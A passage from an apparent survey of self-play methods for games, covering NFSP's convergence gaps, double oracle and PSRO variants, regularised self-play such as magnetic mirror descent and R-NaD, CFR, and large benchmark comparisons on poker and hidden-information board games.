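| **SmooCT** | −17.4 |
| **Hyperborean** | −13.6 |

Strong human professionals win about 40 to 60 in high-stakes online games. NFSP's losses are about as large as the differences among the better half of that year's entrants. Heinrich and Silver therefore call NFSP competitive with superhuman programs, which seems fair for these matches.

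The result is much weaker evidence about exploitability, which they did not measure in this game. The player in these matches was a modified version of the average strategy that always took the action to which the average network gave the highest probability. During training, this version lost only about 20 to SmooCT, while the average strategy itself lost about 50. But it never randomises, which is what made DQN so exploitable in Leduc. An opponent with time to study it could probably win far more than SmooCT did.

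### What the convergence theory covers

Robinson's theorem assumes exact best responses and exact averages, and a neural network provides neither. Leslie and Collins (2006), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, proved that convergence survives some kinds of error. They considered any process in which

new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × (approximate best response + error)

and showed that it converges to the set of equilibria under three conditions:

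- The approximate best response may earn less than the exact one, but the shortfall has to approach zero.
- The step size α has to approach zero, but slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity. Otherwise the average could stall before it reaches equilibrium.
- The accumulated effect of the remaining errors has to die out. Random errors that cancel over time are usually acceptable, but a lasting bias isn't.

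The result holds for two-player zero-sum games, potential games and almost all games in which one player has two actions. The proof extends the continuous-time argument by showing that the averages eventually follow the same paths as continuous fictitious play if the errors vanish. The theorem covers smoothed fictitious play with a falling temperature, and also step sizes of 1/√t, which give recent play more weight. It gives no rate of convergence.

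XFP satisfies these conditions. The first is difficult for the sampled version, because reinforcement learning would have to produce ever better responses to an opponent whose average strategy keeps changing. Heinrich and colleagues showed that this average changes less and less. If a response falls short of the best by ε, then after the opponent's average takes a step of size α, it falls short by at most ε + α(R − ε), where R is the range of possible payoffs. In Leduc nobody can win or lose more than 13 chips, so R is at most 26, and the thousandth update adds at most 0.026 chips to an old response's shortfall. A modest amount of learning per iteration might therefore be enough to keep up. Heinrich and colleagues left open whether any fixed amount guarantees convergence.

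For NFSP there are further gaps in the argument:

- Nobody has shown that the value network's shortfall approaches zero. A network of fixed size may be unable to represent the best response, and Q-learning with neural networks has no general guarantee of finding it.
- The average network may have a lasting bias, for instance in situations that rarely come up.
- The anticipatory parameter stays at 0.1. Even a perfect response to 90% average and 10% best response may not be a best response to the average alone, and this discrepancy need not disappear with more training.

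*Optimize Neural Fictitious Self-Play in Regret Minimization Thinking* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2021) describes NFSP's updates as an instance of Leslie and Collins's process. This accurately describes the design, but the process's convergence guarantee applies to the trained networks only if their errors shrink to zero, and no one has proved that they do. The evidence for NFSP on any particular game is therefore experimental.

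### Later versions

Most later work tries to improve the best response. In *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2019), Zhang, Wang and colleagues first showed how much the approximation slows convergence in simple games. In matching pennies, ordinary fictitious play settled within 200 iterations, while NFSP needed more than 3,000. On a 4×4 board of Othello, NFSP's exploitability kept oscillating. Replacing Q-learning with a tree search, which simulates possible continuations before each move, reduced it.

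Zhang and colleagues also ran several copies of the game in parallel. With this change, exploitability on a simplified Leduc levelled off at about 0.64 after two hours, compared with 0.75 for ordinary NFSP. Both figures are roughly ten times the 0.06 that Heinrich and Silver reported for the standard game, so the result is weak evidence for the parallel version.

Chen and colleagues replaced Q-learning with regret matching, which chooses actions in proportion to how much the player regrets not having taken them. Exploitability fell faster than with NFSP on Leduc, Liar's Dice and tic-tac-toe. They proved that the computed response's shortfall from a true best response disappears, but the proof applies to exact regret matching, and their program uses a neural approximation.

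Other researchers changed more of the method. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) developed ReBeL, which combines self-play with search during both training and play, and reached superhuman performance in no-limit hold'em. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues kept a population of separate best responses instead of merging them into one network, and compared this method with NFSP on Leduc. Across 7,000 training runs on larger games, Rudolph and colleagues found that NFSP usually did worse than simpler policy-gradient methods, though it sometimes came close.

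## Policy-space response oracles: one framework for self-play methods

Fictitious play gives every past response the same weight, so a strategy that should have a third of the total weight has to be the response in about a third of the rounds. This is slow when each round is a training run. Neural Fictitious Self-Play has the same limitation, because its average network imitates past responses in proportion to how often they occurred. A learner that keeps its past responses separate can instead measure how well they perform against one another and calculate the weights directly.

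### The double oracle method

Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum turned this idea into an algorithm in 2003. They called it double oracle, an oracle being any procedure that returns a best response. Each player starts with one or a few strategies and then repeats three steps:

1. Write down the payoff table for only the strategies found so far, and calculate an equilibrium of this restricted game.
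2. For each player, find a best response to the opponent's equilibrium strategy, searching the full game.
3. Add the responses to the players' sets. If neither response would have earned its player anything extra, stop.

In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock, they go through the same sequence:

| Strategies so far | Restricted equilibrium | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
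| **Rock** | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| **Rock, paper** | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| **Rock, paper, scissors** | One third each | No improvement | 0 |

Two added responses lead to the exact equilibrium. Fictitious play needs about 17,800 rounds to bring the duality gap down to 0.01.

The method can safely stop when neither player can improve, because the search for responses covers the full game. Until then, every step adds a new strategy to at least one player's set, so the method must finish if the game is finite. But it may have to add every strategy first, as it did here, and exploitability may not fall until the last step. Double oracle saves work only if the game has an equilibrium that uses a small share of its strategies. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that this holds in many games.

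### The general loop

In a large game, nobody can compute exact best responses or exact payoffs. In 2017 Lanctot and colleagues replaced both with estimates and called the result policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. It works as follows:

1. Each player has a population of policies, which at first contains only one that acts at random.
2. The program plays the policies against one another and records the average results in a payoff table. This table defines a small game, the meta-game, in which a move consists of choosing a policy.
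3. A solver turns the table into a meta-strategy for each player, which is a probability distribution over that player's policies.
4. Each player trains a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the other players' meta-strategies. The opponents don't learn during this run.
5. The new policies join the populations, and the program fills in the missing entries of the table.

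Much of this existed before. Economists and computer scientists already used empirical game-theoretic analysis, in which they simulate a handful of strategies for a game too large to write down and then find an equilibrium of the small game between them. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that Schvartzman and Wellman used reinforcement learning to train responses to such equilibria in 2009, before deep networks were available for it. Researchers who evolved competing populations of programs had also run into cycling and forgetting, and in 2003 Ficici and Pollack proposed a "Nash memory" to preserve the strategies that an equilibrium needs.

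The oracle can be any procedure that produces a good response, including a language model that writes the policy as a program, as in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026).

### Choosing the meta-strategy

Lanctot and colleagues showed that several older methods differ only in how they choose the meta-strategy:

| Weight on the opponent's policies | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| All on the latest finished policy | Iterated best response |
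| All on the policy now in training | Independent reinforcement learning |
| Equal weight on every finished policy | Fictitious play |
| An equilibrium of the meta-game | Double oracle |

Iterated best response cycles forever in rock-paper-scissors. In independent learning, each agent treats the others as part of its environment, although they are changing too. The prioritised sampling in AlphaStar's league is another way to set the weights. Fictitious play is the only method in the table that keeps old policies but doesn't use their payoffs to set the weights, so it can raise a policy's weight only by training the same response again.

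Double oracle uses the payoffs, but Lanctot and colleagues argue that its responses overfit. In the second row of the rock-paper-scissors example, the equilibrium puts all its weight on paper, so a new policy would never meet rock during training. In a game with many decisions, the policy would never visit the situations that only rock-like opponents create, and its behaviour there would be arbitrary. In games that have more than two players or aren't zero-sum, different equilibria can require different play, so a response to one may do badly if the other players follow another.

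Their compromise is to give every policy some minimum weight. One of their solvers, projected replicator dynamics, starts from an equation that biologists use for competing species. If x and y are the two players' meta-strategies and A is the payoff table, the weight on policy k changes at the rate

dxₖ/dt = xₖ[(Ay)ₖ − xᵀAy].

A policy gains weight when it earns more than the current average and loses weight when it earns less. After each small step, the solver moves the weights to the nearest distribution in which every policy has a weight of at least γ divided by the number of policies. With ten policies and γ = 0.4, each policy gets at least 4%.

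In Leduc poker, γ = 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability of the values tested, while γ = 0.1 worked best against fixed opponents. Later solvers regularise in other ways, such as by mixing the equilibrium with a uniform distribution or stopping the equilibrium calculation early. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to design the solver.

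### Playing with strangers

Lanctot and colleagues first measured how badly independent learners overfit to each other, an effect they call joint-policy correlation. They trained several pairs of agents that differed only in the random seed, then had agents from different pairs play together. The proportional loss is (D − O)/D, where D is the average joint reward of agents that trained together and O is the average for agents from different pairs.

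The clearest losses came in laser tag. Two agents move around a grid, seeing only the part near them, and score a point each time they hit the other twice with a beam of light. Being hit costs no points, so the game isn't zero-sum, and both agents can do well. The results on the smallest and largest maps were:

| | Reward with own partner | Reward with a stranger | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Smallest map, independent** | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
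| **Smallest map, PSRO** | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| **Largest map, independent** | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| **Largest map, PSRO** | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |

The losses on a third map were in between. On the largest map, the PSRO agents earned slightly less than the independent learners when paired with partners they had trained with, but almost three times as much when paired with partners they had not. Independent learners lost about 2% or less on two other tasks, collecting apples and walking to a destination, which required little coordination.

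The PSRO agents in these tests were trained with deep cognitive hierarchies, a parallel approximation of PSRO that trains a fixed number of levels at the same time, each against the levels below it. On the largest map, the loss was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten, so most of the improvement came between three and five levels. The effect of the final mixture is less clear. When only the top-level policy played, the loss was higher on two maps but lower on the largest, at 11.8%.

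### Results on Leduc poker

On Leduc poker, PSRO and its parallel version reduced their exploitability faster than Neural Fictitious Self-Play early in training. But their progress then levelled off, and Neural Fictitious Self-Play ended with lower exploitability.

Lanctot and colleagues attribute this to when each method randomizes. PSRO draws one complete policy before each game and follows it to the end. Late in a hand, only the few policies that would have made the same earlier bets are still possible, so the mixture varies little there. An average network can learn a separate probability for each action in every situation, and good poker depends on those probabilities.

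PSRO did better against fixed opponents, including a random player and two players based on an unfinished equilibrium calculation. Its policies had trained specifically to beat flawed opponents, and Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the policies could recognise such flaws and adapt to them during a game. At least in poker, PSRO might therefore be the better choice against weak opponents, while the average network would be better against an opponent with time to prepare.

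### What each step costs

Standard PSRO needs a full training run for every player at every step. In each run, the new policy may have to relearn basic skills, such as how to read the board, before it learns anything specific to the current opponents.

The payoff table also takes a lot of computation, because it has Kⁿ entries when each of n players has K policies. With ten policies each, two players need 100 entries, but six need a million. The parallel version estimates its weights from sampled games instead of storing the table. Simulating games takes considerable time even with two players, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the main bottleneck in PSRO's running time. The paper's remedy includes a cap on the number of policies, with a rule for which one to drop.

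Because of these demands, most projects stop long before PSRO converges, which is risky because exploitability can rise from one step to the next. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a three-strategy game. The paper's numbers fit a game in which B beats A by 1, C beats B by 2, and A and C tie. If both players start with A, the best response is B, and exploitability is 1. Once B joins the population, the restricted equilibrium is always to play B, because B beats A. But C, which neither player has found, beats B by 2, so exploitability rises to 2.

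### Games that need exponentially many steps

Double oracle can also take an extremely long time. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) constructs a game in which two players each secretly choose a number. The player with the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose the highest number allowed.

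Against an opponent who plays 0, the best response is 1. Once both are in the population, the restricted equilibrium is to play 1, and the best response to that is 2. The population keeps growing this way, one number at a time. If players write their number as 30 binary digits, one digit per turn, the game takes only 30 turns and a small diagram describes it completely. But double oracle would need hundreds of millions of steps from a typical random start, and the players would stay highly exploitable throughout.

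With any meta-strategy, including an equilibrium or fictitious play, the population's highest number rises by at most one per step. If m is the highest number in a mixture, m + 1 earns more than 1 on average against it, while any higher number earns exactly 1. The best response is therefore never higher than m + 1.

Neither player in this game sees the other's digits until the end. For games whose moves form a tree, such as poker, Zhang and Sandholm proved an exponential bound only for the case where someone chooses the starting strategies and breaks ties to delay convergence. They note that in practice double oracle usually produces strong play within tens or hundreds of steps, even in games far too large to enumerate.

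Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved a related result in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* about solvers that use only payoffs within the population. For any such solver, any starting strategy and any N, there is a game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. Such a solver produces the same mixture regardless of which strategies are outside the population, so one can design those strategies to make the responses to that mixture useless.

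In some of these games, a different solver reaches equilibrium in at most S + 2 steps, where S is the number of strategies the equilibrium uses. But that solver needs payoffs from the full game, which PSRO is supposed to do without. Its practical use depends on how much of this information a program can feasibly estimate.

### Rewarding diversity

One way to find better responses is to look for variety. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that double oracle stops once its population contains an equilibrium, although there may still be strategies that would exploit weak opponents better. They define the effective diversity of a population as

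d = Σᵢⱼ pᵢpⱼ max(φᵢⱼ, 0),

where p is the population's equilibrium and φᵢⱼ is the payoff to policy i against policy j. It measures how strongly the useful policies beat one another. It is ⅓ for rock, paper and scissors, and 0 if one policy beats all the others.

Their method, called rectified Nash, further trains each policy that has positive weight in the equilibrium, but only against the policies it already beats or ties. Rock, for example, would train against scissors and become a more decisive version of rock. Training it against paper, which beats it, would make it more like scissors and reduce the population's variety. In Colonel Blotto and a second resource game, rectified Nash produced stronger populations than fictitious play and double oracle did with the same number of training runs.

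It can also stop too early. *Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) adds to rock-paper-scissors a fourth strategy that beats each of the others by 2/5. Suppose the population contains rock, paper and scissors in equal proportions.

- Under rectified Nash, rock trains against an even mixture of rock and scissors. Rock itself earns ½ against that mixture, and the fourth strategy earns only 2/5, so the best response is the rock it already has. The same happens with paper and scissors, so the method stops with an exploitability of 2/5.
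- Under double oracle, the new policy trains against all three. Each of them earns 0 on average and the fourth strategy earns 2/5, so double oracle finds it at the next step.

Ignoring one's losses therefore gives up the guarantee that made double oracle attractive. Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, add that AlphaStar's developers had found it more important to fix weaknesses than to amplify strengths. They proposed a measure that counts all policies, including weak ones. Let M be the population's payoff table, with one row per policy, and L = MMᵀ, which records how similar the rows are. Their diversity measure is

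Tr(I − (L + I)⁻¹).

The diversity of a population is the expected size of a random subset of its policies, drawn by a rule under which similar policies rarely appear together. If each policy's row of payoffs has length 1, a population of one policy scores ½. Adding a copy of that policy raises the score only to ⅔, while adding a policy with a completely unrelated pattern of wins and losses raises it to 1. Each new policy trains to maximise its reward plus a constant times the diversity of the enlarged population.

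Perez Nieves and colleagues tested this on recorded payoffs between 888 AlphaStar agents. Their method's exploitability kept falling towards zero with a population of fewer than 50, while that of the other methods levelled off. But the test used a fixed payoff table and no agents learned to play StarCraft, so it provides little evidence of how the diversity bonus works in a real training run.

### Pipelines

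The 2020 paper by McAleer and colleagues was mainly about speeding up training. In their pipeline, several policies train in parallel at different levels. The lowest active policy trains against the equilibrium of the finished policies, and each one above it trains against the equilibrium of all the policies below it. When the lowest active policy stops improving, the program freezes it, and the next one up takes its place. That policy has already trained against an earlier version of its opponents, so it doesn't start from scratch.

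Deep cognitive hierarchies use a similar set of levels, but the lower levels never stop changing. In McAleer and colleagues' experiments, small random changes in the lower levels kept disrupting the levels above, and the method almost never converged on random games unless they gradually reduced the learning rate. The pipeline keeps double oracle's convergence guarantee because a policy joins the population only after training against a fixed mixture.

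On Leduc poker, with three parallel workers, the pipeline reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as fast as a simpler scheme in which all workers trained against the same mixture. McAleer and colleagues also applied it to Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree of about 10⁵⁰ positions. After 820,000 games, it won 71% of its matches against four existing programs, with win rates ranging from 65% to 81%. This shows that the method runs at scale, but it isn't strong evidence of robustness, because those programs couldn't beat even intermediate human players.

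### Preventing exploitability from rising

Anytime double oracle, introduced by McAleer and colleagues in 2022, changes which equilibrium each player calculates. Ordinary double oracle limits both players to their populations, while the anytime version limits one player at a time and lets the opponent use any strategy in the full game. Each player therefore gets the mixture of their own policies with the best worst-case payoff.

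In the game with strategies A, B and C, a player who has A and B now plays A two thirds of the time and B one third. Against this mixture, an opponent earns at most ⅔, by playing either B or C. Exploitability is therefore ⅔, compared with 2 under double oracle and 1 at the start. It cannot rise as the population grows, because the player can still use the old mixture.

Finding this mixture would normally require solving a game nearly as large as the original. Anytime PSRO approximates it by continually training an opponent against the mixture, while a regret-minimising algorithm adjusts the mixture to that opponent. This version doesn't guarantee that exploitability won't rise, because the trained opponent may miss the best exploit. In experiments on Leduc poker and random games, however, exploitability tended not to rise and ended far lower than with ordinary PSRO.

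### Sharing experience between players

Two papers from 2026 propose ways to get more out of each training game. Ordinary PSRO trains each player's response in separate games. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) instead collects one set of games in which all players follow their meta-strategies, and trains all the responses on it. With two players, this halves the number of training games by design, so its value depends on whether the responses are still good.

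The simplest version worked well on Kuhn poker, where the games covered every situation. On Leduc it stopped improving, because good responses lead to situations that the current policies rarely reach, so the data barely contained them. The best remedy was to let players sometimes follow the responses they were still training. When they did so with probability δ = 0.5, the method came close to ordinary PSRO's accuracy on Leduc with half the training games. Making every tenth step an ordinary PSRO step closed the remaining gap. By the paper's budgets, this combination takes 1.1 million training games over 100 steps, compared with 2 million for ordinary PSRO.

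Bighashdel and colleagues also proved that, when the method stops, no player can gain more than ε + 2Rδ by deviating, where ε is the error of the learned responses and R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. The method worked best at δ = 0.5, where 2Rδ equals R. No player can ever gain more than R, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that setting, and the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

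### Choosing the addition that helps most

Zhang and colleagues addressed the weakness in their own theorem with a method called Global PSRO, which estimates some of the missing information about the full game. At each round, it does the following:

1. It draws a pool of mixtures over the population, including the usual equilibrium and some random ones.
2. It trains a single network to respond to all of them, with the mixture as an extra input, which gives one candidate policy per mixture.
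3. For each candidate, it estimates how low exploitability could go if that policy joined the population, using the same kind of continually trained opponent as Anytime PSRO.
4. It adds the best candidate, together with the opponent it trained in order to test that candidate.

They compared it with other methods on Goofspiel, a bidding game, with 13 cards. All methods had the same total budget of game steps, including those Global PSRO spent on testing candidates. The table gives the estimated exploitability of the best available mixture of each population:

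| | 19 million steps | 77 million | 154 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Global PSRO** | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| **PSRO with equilibrium weights** | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| **Anytime PSRO** | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| **PSRO with a diversity bonus** | 0.670 | 0.335 | 0.211 |

Anytime PSRO had a large advantage over ordinary PSRO early on, but none by the end. The diversity bonus made results slightly worse with equilibrium weights but improved them with uniform weights, lowering the final figure from 0.230 to 0.149. Global PSRO lost much of its advantage when Zhang and colleagues had it pick a candidate at random, which suggests that the selection matters more than the variety of candidates.

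These figures rely on trained opponents, so the true values could be higher. They also describe the best mixture of each population, and the budgets don't count the extra games needed to find that mixture. In the tiny game of Kuhn poker, ordinary PSRO was as good or slightly better.

### Giving new strategies a history

A separate line of work changes how the weights adapt when a new strategy is added. Online double oracle, from 2021, adjusts the weights a little every round by the multiplicative-weights rule while searching for new responses. Whenever it finds one, it resets all the weights to be equal, which discards what it had learned about the old strategies.

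Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, avoid the reset by giving the newcomer the weight it would have had if it had been there from the beginning. This takes only one calculation. Since average payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, the total that strategy s would have earned over t rounds is t times u(s), its payoff against the opponent's average strategy so far. Its weight is then proportional to

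exp(ηt u(s)),

where η is the learning rate. For example, if two old strategies have weights 2 and 1 and the newcomer's weight is 3, they get ⅓, ⅙ and ½ of the play. A reset would give each a third.

After T rounds with a final population of k strategies, online double oracle's exploitability is at most of order √(k ln k/T). Wang and colleagues improve this to √(k/T), which is about half as large for 100 strategies, ignoring constants. Their bound requires that new strategies not make up too much of the play when they are added. Their measurements support this condition, but they haven't proved it in general. The bound also covers only opponents who use strategies the method has already found. In experiments on matrix games, poker and Goofspiel, the reconstructed history could put too much weight on a few strategies, and a version that discounted the history did better.

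## Regularised self-play and how it compares with the game-theoretic methods

Fictitious play and double oracle deal with cycling by keeping old strategies and mixing them. With neural networks, that takes an archive of policies or a second network that imitates them. Regularised self-play instead trains only against the latest copy and changes the learner's objective. The objective still rewards winning, but it penalises policies for being too deterministic and for changing too much in one step. With suitable penalties, the cycling dies out and the latest policy itself converges, so no averaging is needed.

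### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simple version called magnetic mirror descent, or MMD. Let qₜ(a) be the average payoff of action a against the opponent's current policy. The learner's next policy is the π that maximises

Σₐ π(a)qₜ(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π, ρ) is the sum of π(a) ln(π(a)/ρ(a)) over all actions a. It measures how far π is from ρ and is zero only when they are the same.

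- **Σₐ π(a)qₜ(a)** is the expected payoff. Maximising this alone would give a best response.
- **α KL(π, ρ)** pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy ρ, the "magnet", with strength α. If ρ is uniform, this penalises certainty.
- **(1/η) KL(π, πₜ)** keeps the new policy close to the current one, πₜ. A small step size η means small changes.

The solution makes πₜ₊₁(a) proportional to

[πₜ(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · exp(ηqₜ(a))]^(1/(1+αη)).

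With α = 0 this is multiplicative weights, the rule that Cheung and Piliouras showed drifting away from equilibrium.

If both players in rock-paper-scissors start with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, rock earns 0 on average, paper ¼ and scissors −¼. With a step size of η = 0.1 and no pull towards a reference policy, the next policy is 50.0%, 25.6% and 24.4%. With a pull of strength α = 0.2 towards a uniform reference, it is 49.7%, 25.8% and 24.6%. The payoffs make the policies circle the equilibrium, while the pull moves them towards it. Close to the equilibrium, one lap takes about 109 rounds in both cases, but each lap is 20% wider than the last without the pull and only about 14% as wide as the last with it.

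Sokota and colleagues proved that this happens in every two-player zero-sum matrix game. If no payoff exceeds L in size and η is at most α/L², the KL divergence between the players' policies and a certain target shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + αη per round.

### Moving the target to equilibrium

Regularised self-play targets the equilibrium of the penalised game. In rock-paper-scissors this is also the equilibrium of the original game, but only because the uniform reference is itself that equilibrium. In general, a uniform reference leads to a quantal response equilibrium, the kind that smoothed fictitious play reaches at temperature α.

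*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which any round with paper counts double. The equilibrium is 40% rock, 20% paper and 40% scissors. With α = 0.2 and a uniform reference, MMD settles at about 37%, 21% and 42%, which has an exploitability of 0.04. Lowering α to 0.02 reduces the exploitability to about 0.003, but it also reduces the largest step the theorem allows from 0.05 to 0.005. Halving the divergence from the target then takes at most about 6,900 rounds, up from about 70. *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, a 2024 paper that applies MMD to language models, describes the same trade-off.

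One remedy is to start with a strong penalty and large steps and shrink both during training. Another is to keep the penalty fixed and move the reference. Sokota and colleagues tried both on four small games, including Leduc poker. In each case the last iterate kept getting closer to equilibrium, although their theorem applies only when the penalty and the reference are both fixed.

An earlier method, regularised Nash dynamics or R-NaD, already moved the reference. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a loop:

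1. Subtract α ln(π(a)/ρ(a)) from a player's reward for taking action a, and add the same amount to the opponent's reward. The game stays zero-sum.
2. Let both players learn in this modified game until their policies stop changing.
3. Make those policies the new references and repeat.

Their example is matching pennies with α = 0.2, where both references initially play heads 99.9% of the time. Solving for the first three resting points gives:

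| Reference updates | Matching player: heads | Other player: heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| **1** | 90% | 26% | 0.63 |
| **2** | 47% | 39% | 0.14 |
| **3** | 48% | 50% | 0.02 |

The penalty is as strong in the last round as in the first, but it stops mattering because the reference has moved almost to equilibrium, where the penalty no longer conflicts with the payoffs.

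*NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for MMD with a moving reference. Every update brings the players strictly closer to equilibrium if they solve each penalised game exactly and some equilibrium gives every pure strategy a positive probability. Neural networks do not solve the games exactly, and large games often have no such equilibrium. The neural version, like Neural Fictitious Self-Play, therefore has no guarantee.

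### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, is the standard way to solve games small enough to store in full. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced it in 2007. Like smoothed fictitious play it minimises regret, but it does so separately at every information state:

1. For each action at each information state, calculate how much more the player would have earned by always choosing that action there. Weight the difference by the probability that chance and the opponent's choices lead to that state, as if the player had been trying to reach it.
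2. Add the result to that action's running total.
3. In the next iteration, choose actions in proportion to their positive totals. Totals of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0.

Small regret at every information state implies small regret in the whole game, so the average strategy converges to equilibrium.

Rudolph and colleagues ran CFR and fictitious play for 512 iterations on several games with millions of information states, using full passes through the game. In the three games without a guaranteed win for the first player, fictitious play was between 7 and 18 times as exploitable as CFR. CFR+, which resets negative totals to zero, was far less exploitable than CFR.

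CFR is harder to combine with neural networks. The most direct method learns from sampled games and corrects for how likely each sample was, which makes the training signal very noisy in long games. A newer method, ESCHER, avoids this correction but has to explore by acting uniformly at random, which may rarely lead to the situations that matter.

CFR's guarantee also applies only to the average strategy. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) tests the rule used in CFR+ on three small matrix games and finds that its last iterate stalls on all of them. The paper offers a variant whose last iterate converges, so regularisation isn't the only way to avoid averaging. Optimistic methods, which predict the opponent's next move, can also avoid it, but according to *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form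 Perfect Equilibrium* (2025), their guarantees often require steps so small that progress is slow.

### Seven thousand training runs

Rudolph and colleagues noticed that MMD's three terms have close counterparts in ordinary policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. The most popular of these methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits the size of each update and usually includes a bonus for entropy (randomness in the policy). This similarity suggests that if MMD works, PPO should work too. PPO's poor record in games with hidden information might be due to careless tuning, since researchers rarely put much effort into the baseline they hope to beat. MMD also needed a larger entropy bonus than people normally use in single-player problems.

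To test this, they wrote software that calculates exact exploitability, typically in under two minutes, for five games:

| Game | Information states |
|---|---|
| **Liar's Dice**, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million |
| **Dark Hex**, 3×3 | 6.1 million |
| **Abrupt Dark Hex**, 3×3 | 27.3 million |
| **Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe** | 6.0 million |
| **Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe** | 23.3 million |

Leduc poker has 936 information sets. In the board games, players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries to take an occupied cell chooses again in the ordinary versions and loses the turn in the abrupt ones.

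They compared seven algorithms: Neural Fictitious Self-Play, PSRO, ESCHER, R-NaD, and three generic policy-gradient methods (MMD, PPO, and PPG, a relative of PPO). For each algorithm, they tried 50 randomly chosen settings on every game, with three random seeds per setting. They then reran the five best settings for each algorithm and game with ten new seeds, so that a lucky run during tuning couldn't decide the result. The 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 evaluation runs of 10 million steps each took over 345,000 hours of processor time.

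The three generic methods did best and were roughly equal. Neural Fictitious Self-Play and R-NaD matched or approached them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every case, and PSRO in almost every case. Matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking.

PSRO's only partial success was in ordinary Dark Hex, where it found an exact equilibrium in some runs. This is also the only one of the five games where the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins. PSRO's weakness at Leduc was that it can't easily randomise late in a game, so it makes sense that it did better where the stronger side doesn't need to randomise.

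Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge several limits to this evidence. Four of their five games are closely related. They tested the original versions of Neural Fictitious Self-Play and PSRO, although dozens of variants exist, and they may have missed good settings. Preliminary runs suggested that every algorithm was still improving at 10 million steps. The step limit probably hurts PSRO most, because it has to divide those steps among many separate training runs. The researchers also expected this result, and one of them, Sokota, co-developed MMD. They published all their runs and code partly so that others could check whether they had treated the rival methods fairly.

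### Follow-up experiments

Yu and colleagues partly answered the objections about tuning and training time. They ran 250,000 updates per method on the two abrupt games and used PPO to train the best responses in both PSRO and Neural Fictitious Self-Play. These two older methods still often converged more slowly than the new one, NashPG, and in some games they never caught up. NashPG is PPO with a penalty for deviating from a reference policy that changes every 10,000 updates.

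The same experiments help explain R-NaD's weak results. R-NaD updates its policy with a less developed rule than PPO's. When Yu and colleagues replaced only that rule with PPO's, results got worse in the smallest games but much better in the larger ones. Most of the gap to NashPG disappeared in the larger games, so the moving reference was evidently not the main problem there.

Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, found that better-tuned policy-gradient methods beat Rudolph and colleagues' figures on three of the five games. They then reduced exploitability by at least another 15% by removing a source of noise. PPO estimates an action's value partly from the randomly chosen actions that follow it. In a single-player problem this randomness fades as the learner becomes more certain, but in a game like poker even a perfect player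 keeps randomising. Their method averages over the possible later actions instead of using only the ones sampled.

Two other tests show that the ranking depends on the details. *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) compares methods on a small takeover auction, where PPG's exploitability reached 0.0007 while Neural Fictitious Self-Play's only fell from 1.83 to 1.16 in 300,000 games. But a plainer policy-gradient method got stuck near 0.37, and PPO's results varied with the random seed. In games where players choose from a continuous range, *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) finds that its regularised method plays well sooner but PSRO ends up closer to equilibrium. A mixed strategy over a continuous range can need several separate peaks, and PSRO adds one with every new policy.

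The older families of methods have also improved. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Global PSRO generally ended with lower exploitability than the other population methods tested. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports faster convergence than earlier neural versions of CFR. Rudolph and colleagues' comparison predates both, so it is stronger evidence against the 2016 and 2017 algorithms than against population methods or regret minimisation in general.

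### Stratego

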